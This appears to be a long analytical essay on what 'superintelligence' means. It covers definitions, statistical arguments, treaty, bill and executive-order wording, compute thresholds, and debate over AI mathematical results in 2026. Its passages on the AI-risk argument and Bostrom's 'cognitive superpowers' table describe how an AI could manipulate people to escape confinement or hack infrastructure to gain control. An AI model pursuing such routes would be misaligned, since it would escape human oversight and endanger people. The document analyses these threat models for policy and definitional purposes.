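Even a perfect correlation between models' scores in different domains would be little evidence of whether a machine surpassed humans in all of them. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 11 and 12 in negotiation, while the best human scores 50 in both. The models' scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation between them, even though the best model is far ahead of the best human in mathematics and far behind in negotiation.

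The statistics also don't capture any ability on which everyone scores the same. If every model scored zero for storing long-term memories, memory would contribute nothing to the correlations, and a factor analysis could not reveal this severe weakness.

A correlation between two abilities in people does not show that they must go together in a machine. People with long arms usually have long legs because the same genes and nutrition affect both, but an engineer can build a robot with long arms and no legs. Good verbal and mathematical ability may likewise often occur together in people because of features of human brains and upbringing that a machine need not have. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and says we lack adequate methods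 for measuring it.

Machines may still have a general factor of their own. Training on a huge range of text seems to improve many abilities at once. But researchers have to establish that such a factor exists by testing machines on many different tasks, and can't infer it from how human scores vary.

### No free lunch

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that every intelligence is specialised for some kind of problem, and that human intelligence is specialised for the problems of being human. He supported this with David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems. Under these theorems, roughly, no problem-solving method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems.

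For example, suppose a machine has seen three zeros and must predict whether the next digit will be 0 or 1. The full sequence is either 0000 or 0001. If both are equally likely, a machine that expects the pattern to continue does exactly as well on average as one that expects it to break. Learning from the past can't help here, because the earlier digits give no information about the next one.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't undermine the concept of superintelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe, so a world that only ever produces zeros counts for more than one that breaks the pattern at some arbitrary point. Bostrom's definition is easier to defend because it covers only domains of interest. Diseases, markets and bridges have regularities that an able mind can learn, since otherwise human experts would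 do no better than guessing.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, bases a more practical argument on limited resources. A machine that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Even with a finite list, training a neural network for one task can make it worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a system that specializes in protein folding to outperform one that also has to do laundry.

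That may well be true, but a superintelligence has to outperform humans, not the best specialised machine in every field. It could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes and still be far better than any biologist. It could also use AlphaFold, as people do. Limited resources would rule out superintelligence only if they kept a general system from greatly exceeding human experts, who are themselves limited to brains that use about 20 watts.

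### Whether humans are general

LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people feel general only because they can't see what they are missing. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because human memory can't hold enough possible sequences of moves. Goldfeder and his co-authors go further and say that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

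Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he described the human brain as an approximate Turing machine, which can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

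Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, their limited memory, time and attention allow them to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the Turing-machine argument proves little, because a brain that can carry out any computation may still be unable to find the right one.

The invention of aircraft is much better evidence. Evolution can't have selected people for their skill at designing jet engines, so human learning must extend well beyond the problems that shaped it. This generality is limited, but it does distinguish a person from a chess program. The claim about Carlsen also supports the case for superintelligence, because if the best human is objectively bad at chess, there is plenty of room above human level, and the same could be true in other fields.

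Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It needn't have mastered these tasks already, so the definition sensibly includes a machine that could outdo every lawyer after an hour in a law library.

SAI is a very broad standard despite its emphasis on specialisation. Its "any task" is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all", although it doesn't require surpassing humans by a large margin. A single system that could learn to surpass us at anything would be as general as Bostrom's definition requires, even if each copy then worked in only one profession.

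The paper proposes to measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new tasks, but learning speed can't always be ranked on one scale either. Suppose one system takes an hour to surpass humans at chess and a year to surpass them at law, while another takes a month for each. To call either one more adaptable overall, someone has to decide how much each task matters. The paper excludes useless tasks but deliberately leaves usefulness undefined.

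Chollet's own definition, from 2019, is also based on learning. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. As Krakauer summarises the argument, enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. This is a good reason to distinguish learning from performance when studying how a mind works. The distinction matters less for judging whether a system is a superintelligence, because a system with superhuman skill in virtually every domain would qualify however inefficiently it had learned.

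### General and instrumental intelligence

Treating intelligence as one quantity can also hide a change of meaning in the middle of an argument. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022), in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, say this happens in a standard argument for catastrophic risk from AI:

1. AI may become superintelligent and escape human control.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
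3. Therefore a superintelligent AI might pursue goals that would be disastrous for us.

They argue that the first premise relies on general intelligence, the broad human kind, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth pursuing. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. A machine that could reflect on its goals might decide that counting grains of sand was pointless. They doubt that a machine unable to reflect on its goals would have the general intelligence the first premise needs.

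The Legg-Hutter measure clearly measures instrumental intelligence, because the environment supplies the rewards and the agent never has to judge whether they are worth having. Legg and Hutter note that the framework would become meaningless if an agent controlled its own rewards, since the perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever.

Müller and Cannon are right that both premises need to use "intelligence" in the same sense, but a defender of the argument can use the broad sense in both. Being able to reason about goals doesn't guarantee that good reasons will change them. A tax lawyer may understand the ethics of tax evasion better than any colleague and still cheat. The sand-counting AI might likewise understand what makes a life worthwhile and keep counting.

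This defence assumes that someone can understand that something is worth doing without wanting to do it at all, which some philosophers deny. The risk argument therefore needs an extra premise about motivation, as Müller and Cannon usefully pointed out. Another reply is to keep the narrower sense. Planning, prediction and persuasion are all instrumental skills, and a machine superhuman at them could be hard to control even if it never questioned its goals. Neither reply affects the definition of superintelligence, which doesn't mention goals.

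### Superiority in each domain

In his 2017 Wired essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do, but that does not make squirrels smarter than people. Kelly expects AI systems to have many different mixtures of abilities that cannot be ranked on a single scale from least to most intelligent.

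Kelly is probably right that intelligence can't be ranked on a single line, but some comparisons are possible even between things with many dimensions. While there may be no good answer to whether a long, thin suitcase is bigger than a short, fat one, a suitcase that is longer, wider and deeper than another is bigger by any sensible standard.

Bostrom's definition requires superiority domain by domain, so it does not depend on an overall score. If a machine beats humans in every domain on a list, it also has the higher weighted average under any positive weights, so people who disagree about whether physics matters more than poetry will still agree that the machine is ahead.

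The comparison does depend on limiting the list. Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any behaviour, they can construct an environment that rewards it forever and punishes every alternative. Even AIXI isn't better in this sense than an agent that does nothing, because some environments reward only doing nothing. Without the words "of interest", or some other restriction that excludes such artificial cases, no superintelligence could be at least as good as humans in every possible environment and better in some.

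The exceptions that "virtually all" allows cause a further problem. Suppose a machine leads humans by 4 points in 99 domains and trails by 2 points in one. If the exception gets a share *w* of the total weight, the machine's average lead is

4(1 − *w*) − 2*w* = 4 − 6*w*

Humans score higher overall only if *w*, the weight on this one domain, is more than two thirds. That would mean the domain mattered more than twice as much as the other 99 combined, so the machine's superiority is still very robust. If the machine trailed by 20 points in that domain instead, the threshold would fall to one sixth. A person might reasonably give that much weight to a major ability such as understanding other people.

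Someone therefore still has to list the domains and decide which failures are important. Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the tasks in the Legg-Hutter measure to those of "current and future human interest", which makes the scale more relevant but leaves open how to draw up the list. Two reasonable lists can give different results for the same jagged system, as the earlier example of splitting and merging domains showed. The domain-by-domain approach works well for a machine that is far ahead of humans nearly everywhere and not far behind anywhere, but it is much less helpful for one that leads in 80% of domains and is poor at the rest.

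Bostrom's definition doesn't rank every pair of superintelligences. One machine might be better at physics and another at politics, though both were far better than any human at each. Both could qualify as superintelligent, and there might be no answer to which was more intelligent. Claims that a machine is "ten times as intelligent" as a person, or halfway to superintelligence, need a numerical scale, and anyone who makes them ought to explain which one they are using.

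## Definitions used in treaties, laws and companies

Treaty drafters, lawmakers and companies have changed what "superintelligence" covers, sometimes so much that their definitions have little in common with Bostrom's. Philosophers can leave the boundary vague because nothing happens to a borderline system as a result of how they classify it. A treaty or criminal law needs a clearer boundary because it has to specify what people may not build. A company may want a word that attracts staff and customers.

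### Definitions based on danger

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building ASI. The paper's introduction describes ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition but allows no exceptions.

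The treaty itself defines an ASI differently, as any AI whose cognitive performance is superhuman enough that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This suits a treaty meant to prevent human extinction, because the introduction's definition would exclude a machine that could kill everyone but wrote poor poetry. The treaty's definition still requires the danger to come from the machine's intelligence, so a simple timer wired to a country's nuclear missiles would not count.

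Bostrom also considered which abilities would make a system powerful, but he kept this separate from his definition. Chapter 6 of his 2014 book lists six "cognitive superpowers":

| Superpower | What the system excels at | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI design and other ways of improving minds | greater intelligence of its own |
| Strategizing | planning, forecasting and setting priorities | distant goals, even against clever opponents |
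| Social manipulation | understanding and persuading people | human supporters, or release from confinement |
| Hacking | finding and exploiting security flaws | computing power, money, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | designing new technologies, such as biotechnology | weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | profitable intellectual work | money to buy influence and equipment |

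A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but a lesser system might have only one or two. Having one could also lead to others. For example, a system that was very good at hacking could steal enough money to hire AI researchers, who might improve its other abilities.

### A narrow danger and a sealed adviser

Suppose a system understands only microbiology and how to run automated laboratories. It could design, make and release a virus that would kill everyone, but it could not draft a contract or hold a conversation. The draft treaty counts this system as an ASI, but Bostrom's definition excludes it because it is narrow, even though it would have the technology research superpower.

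If the system could only design the virus, and people had to make and release it, the system would no longer meet the treaty's definition, because the people would be executing the plan. The definition therefore largely excludes the narrow biotechnology software that Sotos worries terrorists could use, even though the result could be just as deadly.

It is also doubtful that such a narrow system could succeed. People would resist by closing borders, isolating the sick and looking for the source, and a system that understood nothing about governments would struggle to plan around these measures. Destroying humanity may therefore require broad abilities, even though the treaty's definition doesn't mention them. Bostrom thought it conceivable that a specialised engineering AI could have the technology research superpower and no other skills, but he was unsure whether this was possible in practice.

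Bostrom's definition includes a machine that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every domain but sits in a locked room with no network connection and can only answer typed questions. The treaty's definition might not include it, depending on what "could" means. If it means "could with its present connections", someone could turn the machine into an ASI just by connecting it to a network. It makes more sense to ask what the machine could do with ordinary access to the world, especially since the definition refers to its cognitive performance. The list of superpowers is clearer here, because it concerns skills that the machine has whether or not it can use them.

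A definition based on danger also depends on how well people can defend themselves, which is reasonable in a treaty but odd in a description of a mind. If scientists learned to produce a vaccine against any new virus within a day, the microbiology system might stop being an ASI even though it had not changed.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a public appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. By mid-2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

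An introductory paragraph describes the goal of leading AI companies as building superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the appeal itself does not define the term. This description resembles Bostrom's definition but uses "significantly" instead of "greatly" and "essentially all" instead of "virtually all". It is clearer about the comparison group, since "all humans" must include the best expert in each field. But it omits "of interest", so pointless tasks count too.

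The appeal's wording is vague enough for people with very different fears to sign. The same paragraph mentions unemployment, loss of freedom, threats to national security and extinction. Vagueness is an advantage in an appeal because signatories only have to agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet, but a court would need a more detailed definition.

### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. Under their bill, an AI is an artificial superintelligence if it has, or "can easily be modified" to have, all of these characteristics:

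- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The second item describes AGI more than superintelligence, because it does not require a system to outperform humans, and "most" could mean 51%. The other two items add conditions that Bostrom's definition lacks. The sealed adviser, for example, does not work autonomously. It might still qualify, because programmers could easily write software that fed its answers back to it as instructions, so that it continued on its own.

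The bill has not become law. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill, which would ban superintelligence outright. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. As in the Hawley bill, the first test also covers systems that people could easily modify to meet it.

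These definitions classify three hypothetical systems differently: the microbiology system that can release its own virus, the sealed adviser, and a "tireless employee". The employee is about as good as people at most tasks, works unsupervised for months and can rewrite its own code in ways its owners might not be able to control.

| Definition | Microbiology system | Sealed adviser | Tireless employee |
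|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | no | yes | no |
| Draft treaty | yes | probably | probably not |
| Statement on Superintelligence | no | yes | no |
| Hawley bill | no | perhaps, if easily modified | yes |
| Sanders bill | yes | yes | yes |

The Sanders bill covers all three because a system needs to pass only one of its tests. None of the other four definitions clearly covers both the dangerous narrow system and the system that only equals people.

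Some descriptions of Sanders's bill are narrower than its official summary. Cappelletti (2026) writes in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". An AI equivalent to a tireless human employee would not surpass human intelligence, so it would be legal under these descriptions but illegal under the official summary. Voters who support a ban on superintelligence might not expect it to cover AGI as well.

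The wording matters more in this bill than in Hawley's because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Cappelletti. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids. "A broad range of domains" could be challenged as too vague, and so could "human cognitive performance", which could mean a median adult's or a Nobel laureate's.

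The Sanders bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders will try again in January 2027 with a Senate majority behind him, though some of its members may not want a ban.

### Why regulators count computing power

A regulator who wants to prevent superintelligence can't wait to test the finished system, because by then it exists and someone may already have copied it. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. A definition based on the ability to destroy humanity is especially hard to test, because only a catastrophe would prove conclusively that a system meets it.

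One alternative is to judge what a project is likely to produce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reads the Statement on Superintelligence as opposing any action that has a "substantial chance" of directly creating superintelligence. He points out that many of the Statement's critics think superintelligence is years away, so by their own forecasts a reasonable ban would hardly affect AI development for now. This is a fair reply to those critics, but the test depends on forecasts, so a regulator who expected superintelligence next year would stop projects that a more sceptical regulator would approve.

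Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, avoids most of this disagreement. Developers can estimate it before they start. For a typical language model it is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the tokens are the words and parts of words in the model's training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors can check the estimate against the number of chips the developer has and how long they run.

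The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would treat anyone who breaks these limits without permission as trying to build ASI, so an inspector would not have to prove that the result could destroy humanity. People could keep computing power equal to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored buildings. Those chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full theoretical speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

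The limit is deliberately far too low to identify superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit, and was plainly not a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system would need, and that setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

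Hawley's bill also relies on compute. Its main duties apply to developers of any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. They would have to submit their systems to a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. These duties don't depend on the bill's definition of superintelligence, which matters mainly to the officials running the programme. They would advise Congress on whether systems might become superintelligent and how to respond, with nationalisation among the options. The definition's vagueness therefore does less harm than it would in a ban.

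Compute is only a rough proxy for ability. A weather model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would fall under Hawley's bill even if it could only forecast rain, while an efficient general model could stay below the threshold. The proxy also gets worse with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Sudden advances make the decline less predictable. By one estimate, the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed sevenfold.

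The draft treaty addresses this by also restricting research into better training methods, though its drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Hawley's bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but Congress would have to pass a law approving it. If that took two years, the original threshold would by then permit models that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start.

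### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in most official documents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines the new term as what existing US law calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

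Deep Fritz, the chess program Bostrom used as an example of what superintelligence is not, would be a Super Intelligence under the order. So would many spam filters. Unlike Bostrom's definition, the order doesn't require a system to outperform humans across many domains or by a large margin. The system doesn't even have to be good at its one task.

The White House says it is using the new name because today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". This may justify a new name for the leading systems, but the order applies it to all systems. Trump had also complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

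The order has had little legal effect so far because it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models near or past "the high bar of super intelligence", which would keep something like the older meaning.

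Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence now has to be careful about the term, because a law that borrowed the order's definition would outlaw spam filters.

### What companies mean by the word

Companies had begun adding adjectives to "superintelligence" before Trump's order. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He described an assistant that would know its user well and help them reach their goals, and contrasted it with a centralised system that automated all valuable work. He argued that people make progress by pursuing their own aims, so each person should direct their own superintelligence.

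In Zuckerberg's phrase "personal superintelligence", "personal" refers to who would control the system and indicates very little about what it could do. He did not say which domains it would cover or how far it would surpass people in them. An assistant that remembered birthdays, planned holidays and gave sensible career advice would fit much of his description without outperforming any expert. The phrase describes a product goal and leaves open whether a superintelligence must surpass people across a broad range of domains.

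In November 2025, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits they set. He preferred systems built for particular problems to an unbounded, highly autonomous one, because nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. His concept requires human control, which Bostrom's definition leaves open, and requires less breadth than Bostrom's does. If the limits made a system safer partly by leaving it poor at most tasks, it would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

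The term "medical superintelligence" is explicitly limited to one field, as in Bostrom's domain-specific use of "superintelligence". In June 2025 Microsoft tested a system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order before making a diagnosis. At its best it got 85.5% right, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. However, the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI. The test also covered only diagnosis, not other parts of medicine such as comforting a frightened patient or running a hospital ward.

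The start-up Harmonic uses "mathematical superintelligence" for AI that surpasses humans at mathematics. It gives a good reason for starting there: a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so it can catch even confident mistakes. Harmonic also expects mathematical reasoning to help in physics, engineering and computer science. It may well do so, but the term refers only to surpassing humans at mathematics.

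After Trump's order, some companies dropped the adjectives and used "SI" to mean AI. Elon Musk said SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. In *AI 대신 SI* ("SI instead of AI"), a Korean report on the companies' third-quarter results, Moon (2026) counted eight uses of "SI" in Microsoft's letter to shareholders, while Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI". The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that a few hours after Trump called people who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, Salesforce's chief executive announced that the company was renaming its AIForce product SIForce.

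The technology commentator M.G. Siegler (2026, in *SIgh*) calls this "silly signaling", a test of loyalty to Trump that companies can't risk failing. The timing of the Salesforce announcement supports his view. The entrepreneur Guy Zidkia, whom Giella interviewed, more charitably says the new term reflects a real shift from specialised programs to more versatile ones. But "general-purpose AI" already describes that shift without implying that the systems surpass the best human minds.

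In *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* (Tom's Guide), Amanda Caswell argues that people should expect evidence before accepting the new label. Her objection applies less to "mathematical superintelligence", because mathematicians can test that claim by giving the system hard problems. Nobody can test whether the "SI" in SpaceXSI is justified, because the company would have the same name whatever its models could do.

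## Whether the strongest AI systems of 2026 count

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Two days later Elon Musk announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in a post quoted in GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same day that superintelligence "is arriving".

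Musk's post is ambiguous, because he was by then also using "SI" as a new name for AI. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wrote the same day that SpaceX would be using "a lot of SI". But if he had meant only that AI exists, he would have had nothing to announce. EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* reports a more substantial criterion. Musk said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take AI beyond current human ability and so meet his definition of superintelligence.

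Wang's claim was weaker. He worried about losing control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", so he meant the general kind and thought it was still on its way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes him as saying that the remaining obstacles are "no longer intelligence" but know-how in particular fields, "plumbing, and experimentation".

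### What Claude did and what Alpöge did

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. There are about 37.6 billion below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. It implies similar accuracy for larger numbers.

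Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Because a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, volunteers used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. They also ran the proof through several checking programs written in different languages.

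Alpöge contributed to the solution, although many people concluded that AI had solved the problem alone. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he set out to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, then steered the work towards the corresponding part of the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

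Alpöge gives one example for specialists. Mathematicians proved long ago a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof of that version relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. For example, (*x* − 1)² has the root 1 twice. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts to study the primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make his fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of other suggestions like it.

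His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude was asked to resolve the hypothesis and could not, though it found a related result. That fits the view that Alpöge's guidance was essential, but the two attempts are not closely comparable, because the second could also draw on new mathematics.

### From one feat to superintelligence

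Musk's inference seems to run as follows:

1. Proving the Riemann hypothesis takes more intellectual ability than any human has.
2. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.
3. Therefore Claude has more intellectual ability than any human.
4. An AI with more intellectual ability than any human is a superintelligence.
5. Therefore Claude is a superintelligence.

The first premise is plausible but unproven. People had failed for 167 years, but Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of about 900 pages without AI assistance. Masullo says it is far from ready, but if he can repair it, the first premise is false.

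The second premise credits joint work to Claude alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) makes this his first objection. He argues that an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it, so the result doesn't even show that AGI has arrived.

Both problems might be fixable. The argument's worst fault is that "more intellectual ability" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. The proof shows at most that Claude has more ability than any human at one kind of mathematics, but a superintelligence must have more ability at nearly everything.

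A task can be extremely hard for people without requiring all their other abilities, as chess is. The same objection applies if a defender tries to close the gap by adding the premise that the hypothesis is so hard that only a mind superior at nearly everything could prove it. In support of that premise, the defender could cite Wang, who wrote that nothing humanity has accomplished compares with the proof for "sheer intellectual might", and the mathematician Yates (2026), who says in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI has overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of their mental endeavours.

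A calculation with invented numbers shows why a single feat cannot establish that a system is a superintelligence. Suppose a system is equally likely to be a superintelligence or an uneven system, brilliant only at subjects like mathematics. A superintelligence would certainly find a particular proof, while an uneven system would have a 25% chance. If the system finds the proof, the probability that it is a superintelligence rises from 50% to 80%. Suppose it then fails more than half of a set of ordinary paid jobs, as 1% of superintelligences and 80% of uneven systems would. The probability falls to just under 5%.

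In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) criticises people who discount each new achievement. Twenty years ago, he writes, sceptics said they would take AI danger seriously once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems, the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Now that AI has done both, some of them ask for something else. This is a fair complaint about anyone who said they would take the danger seriously and then didn't. But asking for breadth is not a new demand, because Good's 1965 definition already included it.

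An AI system's feat can also be a warning of danger without showing that the system is a superintelligence. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stockpile could not kill anyone yet, but the same process might soon produce material that could. Although Yudkowsky was as worried as anyone, his comparison puts present systems below the dangerous level.

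### Mathematics without a human guide

Other results from autumn 2026 are better evidence than the Riemann proof of what AI can do alone. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science, with a proof checked in Lean. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which one has to choose which statements are true and which are false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition has three parts, as in "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so 100 statements give about 10³⁰. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth of this kind. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had also found the core of a method that avoids it, with no human input.

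This largely answers Marcus's objection about guidance, at least within mathematics. So do the 722 manuscripts OpenAI posted on 6 October, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's earlier post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

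The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems, none of which human mathematicians had solved. A list of open problems can show that a machine is better than people, but it can hardly show that the machine is worse, because it leaves out the problems people find easy.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI, has the opposite limitation. Its problems have known answers, so the score cannot show that a system goes beyond what people know. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score had been about 5% in July 2025. Few if any mathematicians could do well across so many specialities, but once a model solves nearly every problem, the test can't measure how much further its ability extends.

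AI can now reasonably be considered far better than any human at finding proofs, but it is less clear whether it is far better at mathematics as a whole. No human has read all of the Riemann proof, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Luke Sernau and his collaborators have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The original was more than 200 times as long, so it did not explain the result clearly.

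De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that the AI's output is therefore not a proof. It seems simpler to say that mathematicians both establish what is true and explain why. Claude and Alpöge have established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which mathematicians had failed to do since 1859, but people still have to do much of the explaining. A test of mathematical ability should give marks for both.

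AI systems have also had successes outside mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could let an ordinary user take control of a computer. One can still usually test whether the answers to such tasks work.

Marcus thinks this is the main reason for the success in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude could rely on Lean and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing like them. An example from physics gives his argument some support. In late November a physicist working with GPT-6 Astra posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity, and physicists still dispute it, according to VentureBeat. Lean can check the theory's algebra, but not whether the theory describes gravity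 correctly.

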